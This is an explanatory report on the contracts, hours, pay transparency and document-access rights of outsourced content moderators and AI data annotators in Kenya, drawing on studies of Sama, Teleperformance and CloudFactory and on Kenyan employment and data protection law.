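# Employment terms of outsourced content moderators and data annotators in Kenya: hours, contract length and pay transparency

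## Who employs moderators and annotators in Kenya

Companies abroad pay firms in Nairobi to answer customer calls, transcribe recordings, check social media posts and label data used to train AI systems. About 35,000 people work in outsourcing of all kinds in Kenya, according to The Star's *Can Kenya attract the outsourcing jobs of the AI future?* (2025), and the consultancy Genesis thinks the number could reach 100,000 within three or four years with government help. The number who moderate content or label data is unknown. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, knew of no official database or statistics on such workers anywhere on the continent.

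Content moderators and data annotators in Kenya usually work for an outsourcing firm, also called a BPO (for business process outsourcing), rather than for the company whose posts or data they handle. The outsourcing firm writes the employment contract and pays the wages. The company that buys the work, called the client, is a platform such as Facebook or an AI developer such as OpenAI.

### The two jobs

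A content moderator decides whether posts, images or videos break a platform's rules. One Ethiopian moderator in Nairobi told Coda Story (2023) that he had 60 to 70 seconds to judge each item and reviewed hundreds in an eight-hour shift, looking for anything from hate speech to child exploitation. A data annotator, or data labeller, labels data used to train computer systems, or checks existing labels and outputs. Annotators in Nairobi have positioned bunny ears in augmented reality filters and prepared images used to train an unmanned boat to recognise whales.

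The two jobs overlap. Moderators' decisions become training data for automatic detection systems, and some researchers treat moderation as a specialised kind of annotation done in near real time. Workers at Sama, a San Francisco firm with a large Nairobi office, read and classified disturbing material to train OpenAI's ChatGPT, which was annotation but looked much like moderation day to day. Campaigners often call both groups "data workers". *Mise en demeure de Teleperformance sur le devoir de vigilance* (2026), a formal notice from unions and Kenyan groups announced by the French postal and telecommunications union federation CGT-FAPT, also uses the term for both.

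Distinguishing moderators from annotators helps when reading their contracts, because the evidence on each job comes from different people and different years. Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 workers with the African Content Moderators Union. Of these, 78 described themselves as moderators, including 18 who also labelled data, and three had worked only as labellers. The survey therefore supports conclusions about moderators far better than about annotators.

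### From client to worker

Arends (2026) interviewed a Kenyan worker, identified as Grace, for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*. Grace's employer was Sama, and its client was Meta, the owner of Facebook. Sama supplied people to train Meta's AI systems, including the one in its Ray-Ban glasses. Grace arrived at Sama's office at 10 p.m., checked in with a biometric scan and opened Zoho, Sama's attendance software. She worked the rest of the shift in Meta's tools, and Meta's own system tracked her productivity and bathroom breaks until she logged off at 6 a.m.

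In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper revealed that the glasses captured intimate footage of people. Grace said that Meta emptied the queues around midnight on the day of publication and no more work arrived. In April Sama announced 1,108 job losses in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) linked them to the end of the Meta contract. Meta said that Sama was the employer, and Sama said that it had complied with Kenyan law.

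Grace and her colleagues are the only source for the link to the Swedish story, and neither company answered Arends's request for comment. Sama's own press release, quoted in Radio Generation's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Nairobi workers after Meta ends contract* (2026), separately described the sequence of events, in which Meta gave notice, an attempt to keep the contract failed, and Sama then notified its staff.

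A worker's contract depends on a second contract, between the client and the outsourcing firm, which the worker usually never sees. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) describes clients as controlling how long the partnership lasts, what the work must look like and how the firm carries it out. In its 2025 statement *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi*, Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that scores employers on working conditions, attributes part of the strain on workers to demands for high output on tight timelines, with loss of the contract as the penalty. These arrangements are hard to check from outside because, as Rest of World reported in April 2025, legal agreements often limit what outsourcing firms may disclose about the large technology companies they serve.

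Clients can also use this power to benefit workers. Meta told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2025 that its agreements with outsourcing firms require them to provide counselling and pay above the local industry standard. If so, moderators' pay and access to counselling depend partly on contract terms that only Meta and the firms can read.

The outsourcing firm also makes some choices of its own. After a critical assessment by Fairwork (2025), Sama's management raised its lowest salaries, rewrote its overtime policy and changed the wording of its contract templates. Roughly, the client sets the volume of work, the tools and often the targets, while the firm chooses the contract clauses, within the limits of the price the client pays.

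The company named on the contract owes the wages and the notice, and a worker can hold it to the terms without first having to prove a link to a platform. Former moderators have sued Meta as well as the outsourcing firms, but they have to argue their connection to Meta in court. Workers do not all see the relationship the same way. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 68 people named the company they had worked for, and 15 of them chose Facebook or Meta. Most of the 15 also chose an outsourcing firm, but four chose Meta alone, and the researchers could not confirm who had employed those four.

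The outsourcing firm's name can vary between documents. Tighanimine and colleagues compared the papers of two moderators who had worked for Sama at the same location. One moderator's non-disclosure agreement was with "Samasource Kenya Limited" and the other's was with "Samasource Kenya Private Limited". Muthoni gives a third name, "Samasource Kenya EPZ", in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. The variation may be due to a change of registration or to carelessness. Either way, someone with a claim needs to know the exact legal entity, and the name "Sama" alone does not identify it.

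### Sama, Majorel and CloudFactory

Sama had set up in Nairobi by 2015 and recruited partly from the city's informal settlements. According to a January 2023 account in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's collection of press reports, Meta first hired Sama in 2017 to label data, a contract that brought in around 1,500 employees. Within two years, according to the same account, the Nairobi office was also moderating some of the most graphic material on Meta's platforms.

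In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and its work on language data from March. Its statement, which TIME printed, cited the economic climate and a wish to concentrate on computer vision, the labelling of images and video. Sama later called the exit its own difficult decision, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Meta cancelled the deal after the Kenyan operation had led to lawsuits. Outsiders have not seen the contract, which might settle who ended the deal.

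Sama continued its annotation work and kept Meta as a customer until the 2026 notice. Fairwork counted more than 3,000 Sama workers in Kenya in 2025, before Sama lost Meta's business. They labelled and checked data for autonomous vehicle makers, retailers, farming businesses and others. Sama's clients have included Microsoft, NASA, Sony, Verizon and Walmart.

The evidence about Sama therefore has to be divided at March 2023, when the company left content moderation. Both Fairwork assessments, from 2023 and 2025, date from after the exit and describe an annotation company. The contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained from Sama belonged to former moderators, and much of what Sama's former staff reported in the union survey also concerns moderation. A clause in a moderator's contract from before the exit may not appear in an annotator's contract from 2025, even though Sama drafted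 both.

By 2022, Majorel, a Luxembourg company, was moderating TikTok videos from an office in Nairobi's Westlands district. It also took over Meta's moderation contract when Sama left. Teleperformance, a much larger French outsourcing group now also called TP, bought Majorel in 2023, and some moderators kept the same jobs under the new name. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that Teleperformance was moderating for Meta in Ghana by 2025. Moderation also continued in Nairobi. The formal notice of September 2026 is based on interviews with current and former staff there who checked content for a social media platform that the notice does not name.

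The Nairobi office also does work other than content moderation. One of the workers whose papers Tighanimine and colleagues obtained had both moderated content and answered calls for clients such as Zalando, the online clothes retailer.

CloudFactory, the third firm, is an annotation company, and much less is known about its contracts. It began in Kenya in 2014 with simple tasks such as transcription and has taken on a wide range of AI work since 2024, according to a news agency report carried by Citizen Digital. Its client for the whale project was Charles River Analytics, an American robotics firm. An undated company profile on the job site Fuzu also lists Microsoft and the self-driving companies Luminar and nuTonomy as clients, and says CloudFactory has offices in Kenya, Britain, the United States and Nepal.

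In the union survey, 48 people had worked for Sama, 14 for Majorel and seven for CloudFactory. Nearly all the research on this industry has the same imbalance. The trade site Outsource Accelerator reported that CloudFactory, Sama, Teleperformance and the outsourcing company CCI formed a lobby, the Outsourcing Alliance of Kenya, some months before Sama's 2026 cuts. Their shared membership is not evidence that they use the same contract.

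### Job titles that hide the work

Some content moderators have job titles that don't mention moderation, so searching contracts for the word "moderator" will miss them. Tighanimine and colleagues obtained documents for two Teleperformance workers in Kenya whose titles were "Swahili customer service representative grade A" and "Customer service representative grade 1A". The documents did not explain the grades. The first worker was told when hired that the job was translation, but it turned out to be moderation, plus training new staff as a "feel-good manager". The second also took calls for Zalando, so that title was partly accurate.

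At Sama, the title "Content Moderator" appeared in the offer letter and the contract extension but not in the main contract. One Sama worker also had a description of the duties. It covered helping "our community" and handling reports of abuse, but did not mention content moderation or the kind of material the worker would see.

An openDemocracy investigation, republished by ZAM magazine in 2026, describes one way the mismatch may arise. A former Teleperformance employee in Nairobi showed the reporters an offer letter for a customer service job and a second letter that "transferred" the employee to moderation. Three other current or former employees described similar experiences. James Oyange, who moderated TikTok for Majorel, told Coda Story that he too had expected customer service work. Teleperformance denied using false job offers and said that it briefs applicants clearly on the job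 at every stage of hiring. Two other moderators told openDemocracy that they had applied for moderation jobs and got them, so the practice, if it was one, did not affect everyone.

The written evidence covers only a handful of people, but it shows that employees with a customer service title at this company may also moderate content. The title matters to workers because a contract that never mentions disturbing material gives them no warning of it before they sign. Tighanimine and colleagues add that the wrong title could deprive a worker of the breaks or trauma counselling meant for moderators, though they do not report a case in which this happened.

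### Three arrangements and the law behind them

Most of the documents researchers have examined are fixed-term contracts, which end on a set date unless the employer renews them. These contracts are standard at Sama, where Fairwork found that they came with paid leave and private health insurance.

Casual contracts are shorter, often running by the day or for a training period, and carry fewer benefits. New workers at Sama start on a training contract of no more than ten days and then move to a fixed-term one. Fairwork found that Sama's leave and insurance provisions did not cover workers on casual contracts.

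Platform companies present their work as involving no employment contract. Outlier, a service owned by the American company Scale AI, signs up annotators as independent contractors and pays them by the task. Pidoux and colleagues distinguish outsourcing firms, which have human managers, from platforms, which manage people largely through software. Their survey provides little evidence about platform workers, since only three of the 67 people who described where they worked did so entirely remotely. Seven of 63 reported having no contract, which could mean they did platform work or had an employer who never provided one.

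Two bodies of Kenyan law set minimum employment terms. The Employment Act 2007 covers employment from the written contract to dismissal, and the wage orders, which the government issues and updates, set minimum pay by occupation and place. Both apply to employees, including those on short contracts, but not to platform workers classed as independent contractors unless a court decides that the classification is wrong.

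## Getting the contract and judging the evidence

Tighanimine and colleagues report that five former moderators at Sama and Teleperformance wanted to check the terms of their old jobs but couldn't, because the firms had not given them copies of their contracts or non-disclosure agreements at hiring. Some of the five had signed these documents. Nobody has counted how many other workers lack copies. Fairwork looked at Sama's annotation business in 2025 and found written contracts that were generally clear and comprehensive, so missing copies are a documented problem for moderators and a possible one for annotators.

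### What the employer must put in writing

Section 9 of Kenya's *Employment Act* (2007), as Kenya Law publishes it, requires a contract to be in writing if it runs for three months or more, or if the work cannot reasonably be expected to finish within three months. The employer must draw up the contract and get the employee's consent by signature or thumbprint. If the employee cannot understand the language or the provisions, the employer must have the contract explained. Sama's training contracts last ten days at most, so section 9 does not require them to be in writing.

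Section 10 requires the document to include the employer's name, a job description, the start date, the form and duration of the contract, and the place and hours of work. It must also state the pay and how it is calculated, any other benefits, leave, sick pay, the notice period and, for a fixed term, the end date. The employer has two months from the start of the job to give the employee these details, and must still give them to someone who leaves sooner. When a term changes, the employee should receive a written statement of the change within a month.

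The employer must keep the written particulars for five years after the job ends. If it cannot produce them in legal proceedings, it bears the burden of proving or disproving the disputed term, which helps a worker who never got a copy. Tighanimine and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty in Kenya, at least for workers who can get to court, when they write that workers without contracts cannot prove the terms a firm promised them. Withholding the particulars is also an offence, punishable by a fine of up to 100,000 shillings, up to two years in prison, or both.

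The list in section 10 does not mention non-disclosure agreements, so a worker who signed one and left without a copy has no obvious claim to a copy under employment law. Data protection law offers a better way to get one.

### Five requests under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, which they can demand through a subject access request. The organisation has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so it can include a contract, a payslip or a performance rating.

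PersonalData.IO, a Swiss data rights organisation, and the African Content Moderators Union helped five workers use this right to recover employment documents from November 2024 to March 2025. Three had worked for Teleperformance and two for Sama. Each worker first searched the former employer's website for its privacy policy and its data protection officer's contact details. The workers then listed the data they remembered the firm collecting about them, so that they could later spot gaps in the reply. PersonalData.IO's own data protection officer helped draft the requests, and the workers sent them. The first message asked only whether the firm held data about the worker. Once the firm confirmed that it did, the worker sent a longer request for particular kinds of record.

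Sama accepted requests by email. Teleperformance required an online form with preset options, which did not let a worker ask for both access and a machine-readable copy at the same time. Its replies came from a no-reply address. In one case the firm sent a new procedure containing a broken link, and the worker ended up back at the original form. Tighanimine and colleagues compare these obstacles to the "dead end" and "longer than necessary" patterns in guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that coordinates data protection regulators. The comparison is an analogy, since those guidelines concern social media interfaces. Their practical finding that few people without legal help would have kept going is easier to accept.

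When a firm withheld data, the workers sent up to three follow-ups, the last of which invoked their fundamental rights. Only one worker, at Sama, received more documents as a result. The table uses the study's own labels for the workers.

| Worker and firm | What the firm returned | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| W1, Teleperformance | Appointment letter, data collection form, global retention policy | Job description, usable payslips |
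| W2, Teleperformance | Data collection form, global retention policy | Any contract, usable payslips |
| W3, Teleperformance | Contract, offer letter, data collection form | Job description, usable payslips |
| W4, Sama | Contract and extension, offer letter, non-disclosure agreement, redundancy letters, background checks | A performance rating, some payslips and, at first, one page of the non-disclosure agreement |
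| W5, Sama | Contract and extension, non-disclosure agreement, redundancy letters, training records, a "scope of work" document | Offer letter, some payslips |

Teleperformance sent all three of its former employees a link to their payslips. Two could no longer log in, and the third could see the payslips but not download them. Sama's files contained far more and came in four folders, covering personal information, employment, contracts and background checks. But the two Sama files differed from each other, even though the workers had similar jobs.

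Teleperformance told W1 by email that it was keeping the worker's employment data for five years, as Kenya's Employment Act required. It told W2 by email that it deleted many other records, including appraisals, attendance and leave records, building access logs and CCTV footage, once an employee had been off the system for more than 12 or 20 months. The five-year rule in section 10 of the Act covers only the written particulars, so a former moderator who waits two years may still get the contract but find that the clock-in records showing the hours actually worked have been deleted.

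### Which law gives a right to the documents

Both firms at first refused to disclose anything, arguing that Kenyan law applied and the GDPR did not. The researchers pointed to the firms' European operations, and both firms then sent at least part of what the workers had asked for. Tighanimine and colleagues conclude that the GDPR gave these workers enforceable rights. They read the regulation as binding any organisation that processes personal data flowing into or out of the EU, wherever the people concerned live.

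Article 3 of the GDPR, which sets the law's territorial scope, is narrower than that. It covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. It also covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The remaining paragraph deals with places such as embassies. Nothing in the article depends on data crossing the EU's border. The GDPR does have rules on sending data abroad, but they apply to organisations it already covers.

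The moderators' claim therefore depends on whether the firm handled their personnel records in the context of its European office's activities. The argument is plausible for Teleperformance. The group is based in Paris, and it answered two workers in Kenya with a "Global Retention Policy", which suggests that one set of rules governs staff records across the group. The argument looks weaker for Sama. The company is based in San Francisco, and the study offers no evidence that its offices in the Netherlands had anything to do with staff files in Nairobi. Sama nevertheless disclosed much more than Teleperformance did.

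The study reports no ruling from a court or regulator on the point. The firms' change of position shows that insisting worked, but a company may hand over files simply to end a dispute, whether or not the law requires it. The study's statement that Teleperformance violated the GDPR by failing to send W2 a contract needs the same caution. The study also cites a 2025 judgment of France's highest civil court to support treating employment records as personal data. That judgment helps clarify what counts as personal data, but it doesn't settle whether the GDPR applies to an office in Nairobi.

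The firms' first answer did not free them from a duty to disclose, because Kenya has its own access right. Section 26 of Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* (2019) gives people the right to access personal data that an organisation holds about them. The Act defines personal data in practically the same words as the GDPR and applies to any organisation established in Kenya that processes data there. A moderator who has since moved to another country can still use this right, because it depends on where the employer is. Workers can also authorise someone else to make the request, which would allow a union to act for its members.

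The Kenyan right is also faster on paper. Regulation 9 of *The Data Protection (General) Regulations, 2021*, in the Kenya Gazette (2021) governs access requests, and a legal commentary carried by Creamer Media (2025) gives the deadline as seven days. The commentary adds that it is unclear what a firm must do within the seven days to comply, which matters when the file is large. A request for a machine-readable copy has a separate thirty-day limit.

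If a firm refuses a worker's request, the worker can complain to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC). According to the ODPC's *The Data Protection Complaints Handling and Enforcement* (2024), complaining is free, a representative can file for the worker, and the office must acknowledge the complaint within seven days.

The commissioner has already applied the access right to a dispute between a former employee and an employer. Techweez (2026), a Kenyan technology news site, reported that Margaret Nzula asked a savings cooperative for the reference letters it had written about her to a prospective employer. The cooperative refused because it regarded the letters as confidential between employers. The commissioner ordered it to release them and awarded Nzula 250,000 shillings. The ruling is useful to moderators because Nzula obtained the documents themselves and the commissioner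 rejected the employer's confidentiality argument. Moderators who ask for a contract they signed seem to have an easier case than Nzula, who asked for letters she had never seen.

In February 2026, the commissioner faulted the internet provider Zuku for giving a former customer no workable way to object to its continued use of his data, according to the lawyers Nyaburi and Odhiambo. That case involved a customer and a different right, but Teleperformance's online form is open to the same criticism if requests sent through it get no result.

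Enforcement is far from certain. allAfrica reported in January 2026 that the office had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders since the Act came into being. The complaints cover all kinds of data disputes, so the ratio is a poor guide to what a moderator seeking a contract could expect.

Tighanimine and colleagues say African data protection frameworks are weak and do not directly address workers' data. They report no request under the Kenyan Act, so their study does not show whether Sama or Teleperformance would have complied with one. Their case for going through Europe may still be right in practice, since a multinational has more reason to fear a European regulator and the firms did eventually respond.

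The Kenyan Act has one more advantage, which is that it does not depend on being an employee. It also covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Kenya, so an annotator who works for an overseas platform as a contractor can ask for records too. CIPIT's *AI and the African Gig Economy*, a report from a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, suggests that annotators use the right to see and challenge the ratings and reviews that affect their accounts. (The same report cites section 11 of the Employment Act for the list of written particulars, which is in section 10.)

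### The Sama non-disclosure agreement

Sama returned non-disclosure agreements to both former moderators. The document has 17 clauses and is labelled "mutual". Tighanimine and colleagues highlight three of the clauses.

- **Scope (clause 1).** Confidential information includes employee information, personally identifiable information and any information related to the company's operations. The researchers take this to include a worker's own hours, tasks and performance standards.
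- **Duration (clause 6).** The duty of confidentiality lasts for five years after the contract ends. A moderator who left when Sama closed its moderation business in March 2023 would be bound until March 2028.
- **Court orders (clause 7).** Sama can ask a court to order a worker to stop disclosing information, in addition to claiming money.

The first copy that W4 received lacked page 2, which held clauses 4 to 11, including the five-year term and the provision on court orders. W4 got the complete agreement only after a second request. The omission may have been a scanning error, but anyone relying on the first copy would have missed two of the most important clauses.

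A worker who recovers their contract and payslips can use them as evidence in a claim about pay or hours, but on a literal reading of clause 1 of the agreement, these documents are also confidential. A worker who gives them to a journalist or posts them online risks a claim for breach of contract. Tighanimine and colleagues warn that workers will need legal support before they use the documents. They do not say whether the agreement has an exception for disclosure to a lawyer, a labour officer or a court, so a worker would need to check. They also report no case in which Sama enforced the agreement against a moderator, and no Kenyan ruling on whether a court would uphold it.

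Some secrecy is justified because moderators see other people's private messages and images. A clause could protect users' data and clients' systems without covering workers' own employment terms. The study includes no comment from Sama on why it chose the wider wording.

Confidentiality agreements also worried workers outside this small group. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 of the 63 people who answered a question about challenges at work chose strict confidentiality agreements, and 52 chose fear of reprisal for speaking up. The confidentiality complaint came from more than half of those who had worked for Majorel, as well as from former Sama staff. Teleperformance gave none of its three workers a copy of such an agreement, so the wording remains unknown. Sama may since have changed its agreement for annotators, but none of the 22 changes that Fairwork recorded at the company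 in 2025 concerned that agreement.

### Tasks and disturbing material

The recovered papers contain very little about the work itself. The two sets of Teleperformance terms refer to duties in an "attached job description", which the firm did not return. Under both sets, "functions and duties may be altered at the discretion of management." Even if the attachment existed and workers saw it, it would give them little to hold the firm to, because management could change the duties alone.

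Sama's contracts do not describe any tasks. Only W5's file describes duties, in the "scope of work" document, which does not mention moderation or disturbing material. The document nevertheless calls for "high affinity and cultural awareness of political and social situations" in the relevant market, so Sama evidently wanted people with specialised knowledge.

Section 10 of the Employment Act requires a job description, so a contract that neither includes nor attaches one does not comply. The section does not expressly require employers to describe hazards, so it is harder to fault the firms under it for not mentioning the disturbing content.

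Fairwork's test is stricter and requires companies to tell workers about a job's risks, including exposure to violent content, before they accept it. In 2025 Sama revised its health and safety policy to cover task-specific risks and added mental health conditions to its workplace illness policy. Sama had already left content moderation by then, and the changes were to its policies rather than to the contract recruits sign.

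Of the 63 people Pidoux and colleagues surveyed, 40 reported unclear job expectations. This fits the documents, but respondents could also have meant confusing moderation guidelines or shifting targets.

### How far the three main sources go

The contract study is the strongest source on what the clauses contain, because it uses the firms' own documents. It is also the smallest, with three contracts and one appointment letter from four people who had worked for two firms. None of them was hired as an annotator. The workers chose which of their files to share, a sociologist extracted the main clauses, and the group then discussed them. The article prints only excerpts, so readers cannot check a clause against the surrounding text. Tighanimine and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and do not claim it is representative.

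The study is inconsistent about which worker had a series of contract renewals that shrank to a single week. Its discussion of Sama's contracts attributes them to "W3", but its own table lists W3 as a Teleperformance worker on a three-month contract. A later passage attributes the one-week renewal to "the Sama worker", so the history most likely belongs to W4 or W5. It can safely be cited as the experience of one Sama moderator, without a worker label.

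The study's table also lists both Sama workers under Nigeria, although their papers point to jobs in Kenya. The papers name a Kenyan Samasource company, and the contracts refer to travel "in or outside Kenya". Sama's files on the two included work permits and, for one, a tax certificate from the Kenya Revenue Authority. Nigeria is probably their nationality or where they lived when they made the requests. Someone reading only the table could mistake these for Nigerian contracts and judge them by the wrong country's law.

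The union questionnaire reached more people but relies on their memories rather than on documents. Pidoux and colleagues ran it online and anonymously, and the union sent the link through its own network. Nearly all of the 81 respondents were moderators, and 83% were unemployed. Former workers may feel freer to speak, but people in contact with a union are also more likely to have a grievance. Every question was optional, so the number of answers varies. For example, 63 people gave the length of their contract and 58 gave their pay. Figures for individual companies are even rougher, because respondents could name several employers and it is unclear which job their answers describe.

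Union members also helped write the questions, drawing on problems they had met at work, and adjusted the pay brackets to local salaries. Their experience made the questions more relevant, but also more likely to turn up reports of those problems. The percentages cannot be extended from these respondents to all moderators in Kenya.

The same five union members and two of the same researchers worked on both the questionnaire and the contract study, and several of the union members say they lost their jobs because of their advocacy. This does not make the documents less genuine, but agreement between the two studies counts for less than it would between separate teams.

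Fairwork provides that separate check for Sama. It interviewed 32 current and recent workers from Kenya and Uganda for about an hour each and paid them for their time. It also questioned Sama's management and examined its policies. Sama agreed to take part in the second assessment but did not grant access to its sites or approve a survey of the whole workforce. Fairwork found its interviewees through academics, policymakers, unions, worker organisations and a public call on social media. It did not aim for a representative sample, and it may have recruited through some of the same networks as the other studies.

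Fairwork's findings directly support the contract study on at least one clause. Fairwork recorded that Sama's templates had allowed work beyond standard hours without extra pay, in wording much like that in the moderators' contracts. Sama removed the wording during the assessment, saying that it already paid for overtime in practice.

Fairwork's scores need careful reading. Fairwork scores companies out of ten, with two points for each of five principles, and a company must earn the first point under a principle to get the second. Sama scored zero in the initial evaluation in 2023, then five after supplying more evidence and making 24 changes or commitments. In 2025 it scored three, with one point each for pay, conditions and contracts.

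The fall in Sama's Fairwork score from five in 2023 to three in 2025 does not prove that the jobs got worse. In 2023 Fairwork gave some credit for promises. In 2025 it gave points only for existing policies and practices, and for seven of the 24 commitments it could not confirm that Sama had followed through. It also found that some conditions had improved. Sama can see the provisional result and send further evidence before Fairwork settles the final score. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked sufficient proof, which is different from finding a breach.

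## Working hours, shifts and overtime

The contracts that former moderators recovered from Sama and Teleperformance state weekly hours but also let the firm ask for more. An open-ended hours clause allows an employer to require work beyond the stated hours, with no limit. Its effect on a worker depends on whether the firm pays for the extra time and on the limits in Kenyan law.

### The clauses on hours

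Tighanimine and colleagues examined the terms of two Teleperformance workers. Both had a week of 45 to 48 hours, in shifts that supervisors assigned, and their terms included the provision that "additional hours may be required based on business requirements". Supervisors also controlled the working time of anyone employed on a "real time basis". The study does not explain this phrase, which may refer to people who handle live queues.

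Sama's contracts set a 45-hour week. Each employee had to work "whichever shift he or she is assigned" and give the firm their whole attention during business hours and "at such other times as may be necessary". The contracts allowed no extra pay for those other times.

Both firms operated around the clock, so an assigned shift could fall at night. The study does not quote a cap on extra hours or a minimum notice for shift changes from either firm's terms. It also does not give the number of working days per week. A 45-hour week means nine-hour shifts over five days, or seven-and-a-half-hour shifts over six.

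Only Sama's wording rules out pay for extra hours. The Teleperformance wording that Tighanimine and colleagues quote does not mention pay for them. In their discussion, they merge the two firms' terms and write that contracts of 45 to 48 hours allow additional hours "based on business requirements" without compensation. The quoted phrase is from Teleperformance, and the rule on pay is from Sama.

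A worker whose contract doesn't mention overtime pay can claim the legal rate. A former Sama moderator would also have to argue that the term excluding overtime pay was invalid. Tighanimine and colleagues report no reply from either firm about these clauses, although Sama later discussed its own with Fairwork.

### Changes of workplace

Both firms could also change where an employee worked. Teleperformance's terms let it send employees to any other workplace management chose. Sama's equivalent clause required travel "in or outside Kenya" and let the company move the workplace in response to "changing business needs".

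Sama's contracts added that such moves would not adversely affect the employee's status or other terms. Tighanimine and colleagues read this as a way to avoid compensating workers for the disruption, but on its face it is a promise that a move will not reduce the employee's pay or rank. It does not specify who pays the fare or whether the extra travel counts as working time.

Some workers in the study arrived for a shift only to learn that they had to go to a different office. The study does not name the firm or report how often this happened. Workers sent to another office lose time and perhaps money before the paid day starts, and may finish much further from home.

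In 2025 Sama changed its trainee contracts so that trainees do not have to travel for work, beyond their daily commute, without being reimbursed. Fairwork recorded no similar change to the contracts that workers move to after training.

### Kenyan limits on hours

Kenya Law's *The Regulation of Wages (General) Order, 1982* (1982) contains the main limits on working time. They differ for day and night work.

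| Rule | Day work | Night work |
|---|---|---|
| Longest normal week | 52 hours over six days | 60 hours |
| Most hours in any two consecutive weeks, including overtime | 116 | 144 |
| Pay for hours beyond the normal week | 1.5 times the normal hourly rate | 1.5 times the normal hourly rate |
| Pay for work on a rest day or public holiday | Twice the normal hourly rate | Twice the normal hourly rate |

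Every employee also has a right to one whole rest day a week. The employer can postpone it only with the employee's consent, regardless of the contract's terms on assigned shifts. The employee can save up to 14 of these rest days to take as paid leave.

Even under an open-ended hours clause, working hours therefore have a legal limit. A day worker with a 45-hour contract could work at most 26 extra hours over two weeks. The limit for night workers is much higher, at an average of 72 hours a week, and the order gives them no higher rate just for working at night. The order does not define night work, so a firm with rotating shifts could dispute which limit applies. However, the 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. shift that Grace, the Sama worker, described to Arends would be hard to classify as anything but night work.

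The order's conditions of employment apply to all employees outside agriculture, including those of outsourcing firms. The most recent change, Kenya Gazette's *The Regulation of Wages (General) (Amendment) Order, 2026* (2026), took effect on 1 May 2026. It replaced only the schedule of minimum wages and left the rules on hours and overtime in place. The new schedule does not list moderators or annotators, and the nearest occupations are probably general clerk and telephone operator. A worker and a firm might therefore disagree about which minimum wage applies, but the limits on hours are the same for every occupation.

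The Employment Act supports the order. Section 27, as reproduced by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, says an employer must regulate working hours in line with the Act "and any other written law" and give at least one rest day in every seven. Section 26 makes these requirements basic minimum conditions, so a worker does not lose them by signing a contract with an open-ended clause.

It is less clear when overtime starts for someone with a 45-hour contract. The order requires higher pay for time beyond "the normal number of hours per week" and says that a normal week may not exceed 52 hours. A worker could argue that their own normal week is 45 hours and that overtime starts after that, while a firm could argue that it starts after 52. The wording seems to favour the worker, since a week of "not more than" 52 hours can be shorter. Tighanimine and colleagues left the analysis of the contracts under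 Kenyan labour law to future research.

Sama's exclusion of extra pay was open to challenge whether overtime starts after 45 or 52 hours a week. If overtime starts after 45 hours, the exclusion conflicted with the order from the first hour beyond the contracted 45. If it starts after 52, the exclusion conflicted with the order only in weeks longer than 52 hours, and Sama could have required up to seven unpaid extra hours a week.

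The order also entitles employees to an allowance when they work for more than six hours away from their "principal area of employment". Another office in the same city probably does not count as a different area, so a moderator sent across Nairobi would not qualify. The allowance for six to twelve hours away is only five shillings, a rate that seems to date from 1982. After 30 consecutive days the order treats the employee as permanently transferred, and the allowance stops.

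### The eight-hour day

Pidoux and colleagues treat more than eight hours a day as overwork and write that labour law sets an eight-hour standard in Kenya, Ethiopia and Uganda. For Kenya, they cite a web guide from Rivermate, a company that employs staff on behalf of foreign businesses. Kenya's general wage order sets no eight-hour daily limit for adults. WageIndicator, an international reference site on pay and labour law, also notes in *Compensation and Working Time* that Kenya's normal daily hours are "not clearly mentioned", except that workers under 16 may work no more than six hours a day.

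Rivermate's current guidance does not support the claim. Its *Employer of Record in Kenya*, updated in October 2026, describes five eight-hour days as common for professional jobs and typical of the company's contracts, and gives the legal limit as 52 hours over six days. The researchers may have read an earlier version with different wording.

An eight-hour day has some basis in Kenyan rules. According to WageIndicator's *Minimum Wage*, special wage orders for particular sectors usually set a 45-hour week, with eight hours a day from Monday to Friday and five on Saturday. If outsourcing had such an order, its employees might be able to claim the shorter week. Neither Pidoux and colleagues nor Tighanimine and colleagues cite one, so the general order is the safer basis for a claim.

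Under the general order, a six-day worker can average eight hours and 40 minutes a day without exceeding the normal week, and a five-day worker on nine-hour shifts works only 45 hours a week. Working more than eight hours a day may therefore be legal for a moderator. The survey can still show whether people worked longer than their contracts stated.

### Contracted and actual hours

Of the 61 people who told Pidoux and colleagues their contracted hours, 27 (44%) were contracted for more than eight hours a day, 33 for six to eight, and one for four to six. Of the 62 who gave their actual hours, 38 (61%) worked more than eight hours a day, 21 worked six to eight, and three worked four to six.

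The paper later says the 61% worked more than eight hours "despite shorter contracted hours". That cannot be right, because 27 people had contracts for more than eight. Eleven more people worked such days than had contracts for them, a difference equal to about a sixth of those who answered.

The gap between contracted and actual hours was widest at Sama. Eleven Sama workers with contracts for six to eight hours a day said they worked more than eight. They made up 46% of the Sama workers with such contracts, which implies a group of about 24. At Majorel, eight of the ten people who answered had contracts for six to eight hours, and most Majorel workers stayed within that range. Ten people are too few to show that Majorel was the better employer. James Oyange, who moderated TikTok videos at Majorel, told Coda Story that he had worked long hours.

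The broad answer bands obscure how much overtime people worked. Someone with an eight-hour contract who stayed an extra 15 minutes moved up a band, while someone with a nine-hour contract who worked 12 hours did not. Breaks may also have affected the answers. One person may count a nine-hour shift with an hour for lunch as eight hours of work and another as nine, so some of the apparent overtime at Sama could be lunch. The published results show that many respondents worked longer days than their contracts set. But they don't include days worked per week or overtime pay, so they cannot show how many people worked over 52 hours a week or worked unpaid.

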